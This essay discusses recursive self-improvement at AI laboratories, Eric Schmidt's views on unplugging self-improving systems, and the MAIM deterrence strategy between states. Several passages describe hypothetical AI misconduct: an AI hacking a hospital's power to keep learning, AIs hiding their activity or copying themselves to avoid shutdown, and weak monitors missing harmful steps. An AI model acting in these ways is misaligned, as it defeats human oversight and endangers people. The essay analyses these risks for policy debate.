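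Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions might reduce that access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. However, METR's team is less likely to have talked itself into the finding, because it contradicted their own forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

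Mowshowitz also points out how much depends on the unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared, but the internal models rule that out. Outsiders who track only what companies sell will therefore notice an acceleration late. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models have few questions left to get wrong, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models.

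### Just under two

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches that threshold when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a fuller private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated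 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By the time of its share offering, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met it. Her reading is reasonable but uncertain, because the policy compares today's pace with the fastest earlier period, while METR compared it with an average over nineteen months. The estimate of 1.97 also has a margin of error from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish it from 2.

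### What a doubling implies about the researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires making researchers far more than twice as fast. Her argument uses the same factors as the growth equation described earlier.

Models improve for two reasons. Companies train them with more compute, which grows at some rate c, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute, which improve at some rate a. Total progress is c + a. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, the whole gain has to come from better methods, which must now improve at a rate of 2a + c. That is faster than before by a factor of

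2 + c/a

Methods must be improving three times as fast as before if they and compute had contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods had contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two count equally, so with the same compute, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Finding methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, keeping up the new pace takes more help every month, and she estimates a gain of about ten times in the work researchers get through, with a wide margin of error. She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as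 many people.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. Cotra is struck by how well this matches her result, but the agreement deserves little weight because people judge their own speed badly. Her result also depends heavily on the square root. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from AI companies' spending, the researchers' output would have had to rise between 8 and 27 times. The upper end is hard to believe. Either compute holds research back less than their estimate implies, or AI has done less for progress than METR thinks.

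Her arithmetic also suggests the limits Schmidt's million agents would face. If she is right, researchers at one of the world's best laboratories now work as if they had ten times as much time, yet progress has only doubled. But the gain is growing. In her subtitle, she notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that each round of faster progress feeds into the next without running short of compute or ideas, and Anthropic removed the evidence on bottlenecks.

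### Google DeepMind's different answer

The most direct evidence against a general speed-up comes from Google. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published that month by the news site Decrypt, an internal index of model ability had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

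Decrypt also reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at DeepMind still needed a human to steer them or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. AI therefore completed only about one change in eight by itself. The 88 per cent figure is more useful than the share of code that AI writes, because it measures how often a person is needed.

Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in a 29 November interview with the *Financial Times*. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he credited it with the run of four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. By self-improvement he meant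 AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors. He did not suggest that this process ran by itself, and he said that people would continue to oversee it.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Progress can stay steady even when AI does much of the work, if each gain is harder to find than the last and AI's help only offsets the added difficulty. The two accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the series that includes Argon, but Google had just credited compute and investment for Argon itself. Perhaps some of the investment went into AI tools for researchers. The October finding is better evidence of the pace of progress because it comes from a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure. The quick series of releases does not prove rapid progress either, since the four models differ mainly in how they trade speed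 against depth.

Anthropic and Google may be in different positions. Anthropic is strong in coding models, and The Decoder mentions a report that some DeepMind employees were allowed to use Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that they found it better for some work than Google's own tools. If AI assistance speeds up research only once it passes a certain quality, one laboratory could reach that point months before another. The two companies also measured progress with different indexes, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR widened the comparison.

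### Better methods or more compute

Cotra's estimate depends on how much of AI's progress before the acceleration came from better methods and how much from compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose 2020 paper measured the scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that outside estimates of its training compute had usually been too high.

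Schmidt had said that superintelligence would arrive "just based on scaling", but Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, now credits most of the recent gains to better methods. This makes a software explosion more plausible, because AI researchers could keep finding better methods with a fixed stock of chips. It also brings Cotra's first factor closer to two, since c is small compared with a. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their methods. He is describing his own company's unpublished figures, so nobody outside can check how he divided the credit between methods and compute.

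### The mathematicians

Schmidt's other prediction for the year to April 2026 was that AI would do mathematics as well as the best graduate students. AI has since gone far beyond that. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and produced hundreds of papers on open problems the next month.

The consensus was right about mathematics, and if anything too cautious. Schmidt was also right that mathematics and software would advance first. But solving a hard problem is still not superintelligence as he defined it in Paris, which required a proof that nobody could follow.

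These results are weaker evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research. A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, but testing an equally good idea for training a language model would mean waiting for training runs, possibly large ones, and the results might still be ambiguous.

### Assistance, automation and goals

AI is clearly now assisting in its own development, which meets Schmidt's loose definition of self-improvement. Every leading laboratory uses AI for most of its code, and at Anthropic this assistance has probably come close to doubling the pace of progress.

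Automation has only begun. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" that it soon might. Google's 88 per cent figure points the same way. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The trend behind this extrapolation is real, but the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, and by the formula for coding time they limit the speed of the whole process.

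No laboratory has shown a system that sets its own learning goals. People set the goal in each of the results above: the benchmarks in Anthropic's index, the training code in its speed test, and the Navier–Stokes problem. At Harvard, Schmidt used the stricter sense of self-improvement, in which the system sets its own goals, and said it did not exist at the time. That is still the case a year later.

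There is a good case for dropping "self" from "recursive self-improvement" until AI systems do improve themselves. A Claude model does not get better by doing research, because its parameters don't change. Its work goes into a different model, which Anthropic decides to train, pays for and tests against standards its staff have chosen. If anything is improving itself, it is the company, with its people, chips and models together. Calling this self-improvement by AI leaves out the people and makes a series of business decisions sound like something machines do on their own.

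A defender of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" can argue that I. J. Good's line of machines, each designing the next, would improve as a whole whether or not a manager approved every generation. That is a fair description of a fully automated laboratory, but at DeepMind in October, people still had a hand in seven out of eight code changes.

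## What does Schmidt think it means for safety?

Schmidt's safety concerns begin when AI systems learn without human involvement. In an earlier talk at Harvard, partly transcribed by Effective Altruism Forum contributor Nikola, he said, "As long as the system isn't busy learning on its own, you're okay." He thinks a system that does learn on its own could escape human control, and that people must be ready to switch it off. But he thinks nobody can stop AI development, and he does not want to slow it down. These views are consistent only if a clear warning comes while people can still act on it.

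### The hospital's electricity

Schmidt explained the danger in that talk with a story about "an evil person" who tells a computer to learn everything, try really hard and start right now. The computer learns French, science and politics. At some point it learns that it depends on electricity and decides that it needs more, so it hacks into a hospital and takes the hospital's supply.

Nobody in the story told the computer to hurt patients. It takes the electricity because more power lets it learn more, and it would have the same reason to take money or other computers, or to stop anyone from turning it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Besides an ambitious goal, the story requires that the computer be skilled enough to break into a power system, that it have a connection to the outside world, and that its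 developers have failed to make it put patients before its task.

In March 2026, Schmidt defined real self-improvement as a system that could obey the command to start and learn everything, a milestone that researchers were working towards. He had earlier imagined an evil person typing almost the same instruction.

Schmidt's best-known warning, from April 2025, was probably about where he thought AI was heading, though it sounds as if the danger had already arrived. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quotes him as saying, "The computers are now doing self-improvement", just before he remarks that they don't have to listen to us anymore. But in the same article he also says that scientists were in charge, with AI helping them, and calls this "the right order". Eight months later, he told Harvard students that AI did not yet learn on its own.

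His rule that people are "okay" until then is too comforting. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most caused no known real-world harm, but the models involved don't set their own learning goals. Schmidt himself has named dangers that don't depend on self-improvement. In March 2026 he worried that agents from different companies would have unpredictable effects when combined, and that chatbots were contributing to suicides among young teenagers.

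### A hand on the plug

Schmidt's remedy is to unplug the systems. In the earlier Harvard talk, he described computers that talk to one another in a language people can't understand while their joint intelligence rises very rapidly, and said, "We're going to unplug them all." He was more tentative in an ABC News interview in December 2024, saying that once a system can improve itself "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). He also said that somebody had better have a hand on the plug, and that people would have to make sure the AI couldn't block the attempt. By December 2025 he was saying only that somebody would have to raise a hand and say, "We just went too far", and he admitted that there was no agreement on where that point was (The Harvard Crimson).

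He gave the students a reason that goes beyond avoiding disaster, telling them there was "no higher duty than to preserve human agency and human freedom". By agency he meant that people, not computers, should be in charge. On this view, a superintelligence that kept everyone healthy and rich but made all the important decisions would still be a failure. Being able to pull the plug does little to prevent that outcome, because people might hand over their decisions gradually and willingly, with no emergency to prompt a shutdown.

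Schmidt does not want technologists to settle this alone. He told ABC that Henry Kissinger, his co-author on a book about AI, felt strongly that the future of intelligence should not be left to "people like me". At the Abundance Summit he asked for experts in politics, history, psychology and ethics to work on it together, and mentioned an informal group he runs that discusses the subject every week.

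In July 2025 he also discussed containing superintelligence with weaker systems, according to RAISE Summit. This usually means having a less capable AI, which people have good reason to trust, monitor the stronger one and alert them to anything suspicious. People would need this help because they could not read the output of a million agents. But a weak AI that can't follow a long business or military plan may not notice that one step in it is harmful. The method is most promising while the two systems are close in ability, and an intelligence explosion would soon widen the gap between them.

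### A modest Chernobyl

At the Abundance Summit, Diamandis reminded Schmidt that he had more than once said the world might need a "modest Chernobyl-like death event" to wake up to the risks of AI. Schmidt still believed this, but said he meant it as a description, not an endorsement. His examples were a biological or nuclear attack that AI had helped to cause. He imagined the leaders of China and the United States meeting afterwards and recognising that they faced this danger together, however much they disliked each other. "My sense is that will happen, but I don't know when," he said.

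Chernobyl partly supports him. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that obliges countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They would hardly have moved so fast without the disaster. But the convention covered only reporting, and another reactor at the same plant kept running until 2000.

Even five months of negotiations could be too slow for AI. Olson describes a September 2026 white paper by Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, and other leading researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warn that an intelligence explosion could fit a year's advances into weeks. If a year's progress took four weeks, AI would advance by more than five years during five months of negotiations.

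Schmidt's examples also have little to do with his main fear. If terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, governments would learn to control who can get dangerous help from a model, but they might leave automated AI research alone. To teach them about self-improving systems, a disaster would have to come from one, and there is no particular reason to expect that disaster to be small.

Calling the remark descriptive also doesn't fully resolve the discomfort it causes. Schmidt says he spends a lot of time with governments, so he is better placed than most people to help them cooperate before anyone dies. He has made one attempt, in March 2025, when he and two co-authors warned against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*) and proposed deterrence between states instead.

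### Who would unplug what?

In the same March 2026 conversation, according to The Singju Post's transcript, Schmidt said AI was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation". He ended by saying, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down." He wanted to shape AI, stop it from crossing certain lines, such as harming children, and have America do whatever it took to win the race.

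If no government or company can stop AI, it is unclear who could pull the plug. The most sensible reading is that he meant nobody can halt AI research everywhere, but a company can still turn off one dangerous system in its own building. He also said "any single" corporation, which leaves open that several companies or governments could do together what none can do alone. On this reading, the disaster he expects matters a great deal because it would finally lead them to cooperate.

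Turning off one system is easy at first. Schmidt says a standard new data centre is about half a mile long. That is too big to hide, and its operator or the electricity company could cut it off. Shutting down the AI gets harder once the same model is running in many data centres, or once anyone can download its weights. If the hospital in Schmidt's story also relied on the AI to run its wards, unplugging it would endanger the patients the shutdown was meant to protect, and the people in charge might hesitate long enough to make things worse.

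The company would also have a strong reason to delay a shutdown. InternetUA's summary of Schmidt's conversation with Tangen puts China about six months behind the United States. By that estimate, an American laboratory that turned off its best system for more than six months would risk losing the lead that Schmidt wants the country to keep. The company would want to be certain of the danger first, and it may not be certain until the system has done something serious.

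### Would anyone see the threshold?

Schmidt has a good reply to this. He said at Harvard that most people in the industry who had thought about self-improvement expected "a very serious regulatory response" when it began, and that this made sense to him. If laboratories and regulators will act once AI reaches a visible threshold, slowing down before then is unnecessary and would delay medical and scientific advances to avoid a danger that, by his estimate, is still some years away.

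The events of September 2026 give this reply some support, because three AI chief executives called for caution without needing a disaster like Chernobyl to prompt them. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk agreed with him that same day. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman said soon afterwards that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

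Nothing comparable happened in the White House. Two days after Amodei's article, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The industry was also divided (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Calling for a slowdown is also much easier than carrying one out. METR finished its work at Anthropic almost seven weeks after Amodei's article and still found nothing obvious that would stop the acceleration there over the next year.

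The deeper difficulty is that self-improvement may not begin on any particular day. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, points out that companies define it differently. In the loose sense, it began years ago. Anthropic reported in September that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development. By "leading" it meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That share can rise by a few points at a time until it nears 100, without any obvious moment for a regulator to step in.

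The effect on speed would not be so gradual. Suppose that AI does a share p of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. By the formula for coding time, the whole process can then be at most

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast as before. At 26 per cent, the limit is about 1.35, and five more points raise it only to 1.45. At 90 per cent the limit is 10, and the same five points double it to 20. An outsider who watched only the pace of progress would see little to worry about for most of the way, and then a great deal in the last few months. A shortage of compute for experiments would soften the rise, and Claude is not nearly instant in the work it leads. But the formula shows why a regulator who waits for alarming speed will probably act late, and should watch the share of research that AI does instead.

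People can set a threshold for a gradual change. A driver's blood alcohol rises smoothly, but most countries set a legal limit. The limit works because legislators set it in advance and the police, rather than the driver, measure the alcohol. Anthropic has set a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, but it does most of the measuring itself and decides how much of the evidence outsiders may read.

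The white paper Olson describes calls for governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research. It also calls for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and a way to pause the work if necessary. Schmidt could support all of this without slowing anything down today. His position would be much more convincing if he did, because someone would then have both the information and the authority to pull the plug. At the Abundance Summit he asked for "political will" but did not say what politicians should do.

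Schmidt's threshold is a system that decides for itself what to learn. That is clearer than a percentage and would be easy to recognise, but it comes very late. By the rule he gave at Harvard, everyone would still be "okay" even if his million agents produced what he called a superintelligence moment, because they would be working towards test scores that people had chosen and so would never cross the threshold.

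### The case for a pause

Other people accept dates like those of the San Francisco consensus and conclude that companies should stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year, wants a pause until researchers are much better at securing such systems and making them do what people intend. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told the Associated Press that building fully autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

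Aguirre and Schmidt both think the greatest danger is an AI system that no longer needs people. Aguirre concludes that nobody should build it, while Schmidt expects someone to build it and wants a person ready to unplug it. The argument for Aguirre's conclusion is that unplugging the system is least reliable when people most need to do it. An AI that can design its successors may also be able to hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere. In the white paper's words, once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

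The main argument against a pause is that it is useless unless everyone takes part. If one company or country stops alone, the others continue, and the most cautious developers lose their influence. Schmidt's remark that no single government or company can stop AI is a version of this argument. It is a strong argument against pausing alone but a much weaker one against a joint pause, which is what most serious advocates want. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, agreed in their conversation for Patel that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

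A subtler worry is that governments could pause too early. Political support for a pause is limited, and if they use it up years too soon, they may have none left when AI can do real damage. Patel published their debate under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This resembles Schmidt's belief that people need to see a disaster first. The main question is whether the public would understand in time without one. Some people already want a pause. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, pictures demonstrators in London marching between AI companies' offices to demand a halt until laws are in place.

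Schmidt conceded a point that helps advocates of a pause. He said in March that if everyone stopped today, AI would still have advanced humanity, because today's reasoning systems are already such good partners for people. A pause would therefore keep much of the benefit and delay the rest. It is fair to ask how much harm the delay would do, since the delayed benefits might include cures for diseases that are killing people now.

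### Those who think the danger is overstated

After Schmidt's ABC interview, the technology news site Gizmodo called generative AI "deeply flawed" and almost certainly not close to overtaking humans. It accused him of serving his own interests, since he had a defence start-up to promote, but conceded that AI often behaves in ways its makers can't predict.

The forecast has held up poorly, because AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The point about money is better, but it is stronger against some of Schmidt's claims than others. Warnings about dangerous AI may help to sell weapons that defend against it, and his refusal to slow down suits his stake in Anthropic and his data-centre company. But talk of unplugging the most advanced systems doesn't help those investments. His motives are a reason to check his arguments carefully, but not proof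 that they are wrong.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, makes a sceptic's case about self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). If there is no explosion, Schmidt's refusal to slow down looks much more reasonable, because governments would have years to notice problems and fix them. The white paper acknowledges that a shortage of compute, diminishing returns or slow training runs might each prevent the scenarios it warns about. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells most of the chips used for AI, goes further and wants developers to hurry. At the San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call in September, his advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

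In practice, Schmidt is closer to this last group than his warnings suggest. He complained in 2026 that "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits", and TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* replied that Americans might understand AI and dislike what it is doing. Schmidt is right that the benefits are large, but since he expects a deadly accident himself, he can hardly blame the public's unease on poor marketing.

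### Did he change his mind in 2026?

There is no good evidence that Schmidt came to favour a slowdown. In July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders in a public warning, but it was about what AI could do to the economy (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). InternetUA's summary of his conversation with Tangen contrasts America, which moves fast and corrects its mistakes along the way, with Europe, which has chosen "total restrictions" and is falling behind. Correcting mistakes along the way is a sound policy for most technologies, but it fails if the mistake is building a system that people can no longer correct, which is the one he has warned about most.

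The social media post that Mark republished at the end of November would matter more, if it is accurate, because it quotes Schmidt as saying of recursive self-improvement, "It's occurring now, this month". In 2024 he had told ABC that the time to think seriously about unplugging a system was when it could improve itself, though the post doesn't quote him on unplugging. He may have meant self-improvement only in the looser sense. The post also quotes the start of a sentence about "the moment when the slope", and in March he had used "slope" for the rise in test scores after a company switches on its million agents.

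## Why did Schmidt propose deterrence between states?

Schmidt proposed deterrence because he thinks that self-improving AI could give one country a lead that no other could close, and that its rivals would attack the project to prevent this. He made the case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, a month before he introduced the phrase "San Francisco consensus". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI laboratories and worked for the American military.

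Schmidt and his co-authors expect a tense balance in which no state dares to pursue superintelligence unilaterally, because the others would sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. They think the balance is already forming and could be stable if governments maintain it.

### How one state could pull ahead

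Schmidt and his co-authors mainly fear what they call an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines it as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from AI that assists researchers. Hendrycks wrote this reply to the paper's critics with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center. Schmidt and Wang did not sign it.

Recursive self-improvement matters so much because it could turn a short lead into a long one. China is about six months behind the United States, according to an estimate in Schmidt's October 2026 conversation with Tangen. If an American laboratory began to advance at ten times the old pace, the speed-up the paper uses as an illustration, it would make five years' worth of progress in six months, while its Chinese rivals made half a year's. The gap would grow from six months to five years.

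Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that far ahead could quickly develop "superweapons", such as missile defences that could neutralise a rival's nuclear arsenal. They worry less about any particular weapon than about a state that can keep inventing new ones faster than others can respond. They point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

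Rivals would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, because the AI would then threaten everyone. Even allies might therefore object to a recursion.

Critics first question whether any state would gain a decisive lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that progress may come without a sudden jump, that China could steal the leading model, and that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals well enough to strike back. Michael Mazarr studies deterrence at RAND, a research institute that has long advised the Pentagon. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and any practical advantage.

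A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, written from their side, accepts that neither country would have much reason to attack if everyone were confident that the gap between them would stay small. But governments can't be confident of that, and Mazarr agrees that what they believe will matter at least as much as what is true. Deterrence therefore requires only that powerful governments come to believe the San Francisco consensus, whether or not it is right.

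### Why not a Manhattan Project?

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI before anyone else, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Schmidt and his co-authors reject the idea because it assumes that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence, without trying to stop the project.

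The wartime project benefited from secrecy and from enemies who had no practical way to reach its factories. An AI project of that scale would have neither advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". America's nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, which the Soviet Union spent catching up. A rival that expected to fall permanently behind in an AI race would have a much stronger reason to attack early.

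*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by two of the same authors, reverses the roles for American readers. It argues that if Beijing were about to reach self-improving superintelligence first, the United States might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that it should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about an American project.

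This is a strong argument against an open bid for monopoly, and it applies to companies as well as governments. Chinese leaders would see little difference between a private laboratory that automated its research and a federal one. It is a weaker argument against government involvement in general, because a state-run project could be the easiest kind to inspect.

The paper also rejects both leaving AI companies alone and relying on a moratorium that nobody can enforce. It proposes a plan that combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

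### From spying to missiles

Under MAIM, states would respond to a threatening project in steps, so that each side has a chance to back down. They would begin with espionage to learn what the rival is building. Next would come covert sabotage, in which an insider might tamper with the training data or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. After that, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on the data centre would be a later step, though Schmidt and his co-authors think they would probably be unnecessary. A state could then escalate to wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI.

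Schmidt and his co-authors want governments to announce these steps in advance and discuss with one another what would trigger them. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. Above all, they want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that nobody else could disable them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed by treaty in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

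Nonproliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists and other groups that might use AI to make a pathogen or attack infrastructure. The TIME article proposes treating advanced chips "more like uranium", with records of where each one goes, limits on what the chips can do and powers for federal agencies to close smuggling routes. The paper adds protection for model weights and safeguards against misuse by customers. Competitiveness means keeping the country strong without seeking a monopoly. The strategy calls for secure supply chains for military equipment and more chips designed and made in America, because dependence on Taiwan is a "glaring vulnerability".

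The three parts partly conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja say the fragile chip supply chain helps make a rival's AI project easy to disrupt, but the competitiveness plan would make America's chain less fragile. Theft of a leading model could also steady the balance by closing the gap between rivals, and the commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls it arguably a type of maiming attack. Security strong enough to keep out Chinese intelligence would therefore weaken deterrence, but anything less might also let in criminals.

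### Would a rival find out in time?

Suppose that state A is close to automating its AI research and state B is behind. MAIM restrains A only if B can detect the project in time, is able to disable it, and would rather do so than wait. Let T be the time between the start of automated research and the point at which A's lead becomes decisive. If B needs a time d to notice and s to decide and act, then it needs

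d + s < T

If it takes longer, A gains its dominance, or loses control of its AI, before B responds. A might also expect this and see no reason to hold back.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in his essay *Refining MAIM* that a recursion might run too fast for anyone to identify it and react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years between a recursion and superintelligence. The growth equation described earlier gives a range of three weeks to six months, depending on how well research can be divided among many people. A spy agency might detect a recursion in time if it took six months, but is unlikely to if it took three weeks.

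Another difficulty, besides speed, is that states can count chips and data centres but can't easily see a better algorithm, as Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that had taken far less computing power than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold warns that Washington might take a large order of chips for a national cloud service as a sign of a race to superintelligence and attack needlessly, or might miss a real breakthrough.

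METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which shows how hard the speed-up is to measure even for evaluators the company invited. Foreign spies would need a better estimate, made from stolen fragments of information while the company tried to stop them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes transparency as the remedy, including AI tools that could inspect a data centre without revealing its secrets. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Abecassis finds the plan circular, because B is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. B could instead threaten something else, such as trade or non-AI targets, but Abecassis considers that unprecedented and close to blackmail.

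Detection therefore also depends on how many years remain before self-improvement begins. If the San Francisco consensus is right that it will begin in 2027 or 2028, governments have almost no time to negotiate inspections. Schmidt's own estimate at Harvard was the end of 2029, which would give them a little more.

### Where is the line?

B also needs to know what to look for. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months and be visible enough to disrupt. Wildeford and Delaney consider this a less clear signal than a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. A could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none of them justifies an attack. For example, Claude reportedly leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research. If such a share rose gradually, B would struggle to justify bombing a data centre at 60 per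 cent when it had done nothing at 55.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence works without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. Laws also rely on words like "reasonable". These are fair examples, but in each case somebody judges harm that has already happened. Under MAIM, B would have to judge a future danger from the outside and use force before the harm occurs. A vague line would then let A advance gradually and give a nervous B an excuse to attack too soon.

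Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of large numbers of chips in data centres. Inspectors can see both, and states would have years to respond to a breach. But countries would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI, and Schmidt opposes that sort of slowdown.

### Could a rival stop the project?

If B can see A's project but can't disable it, A has no reason to stop. The critics think B could delay the project but probably couldn't prevent it from succeeding.

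Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after sabotage they can go back to the last undamaged copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He has taken part in war games about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other. This slowed their projects, but he has yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted them. A few exercises can't settle whether sabotage could stop a real project, and the players may have underestimated what real agencies can do.

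Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might train a model across many sites or bury its most important computers. Mazarr objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underestimate how exposed today's projects are. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few buildings, and defending those buildings would take time and money that a competitor would spend on research. They also argue that B's threats can help without stopping A completely. Resources that A puts into armour and secrecy are not available for research, and hiding the project reveals A's intentions to everyone.

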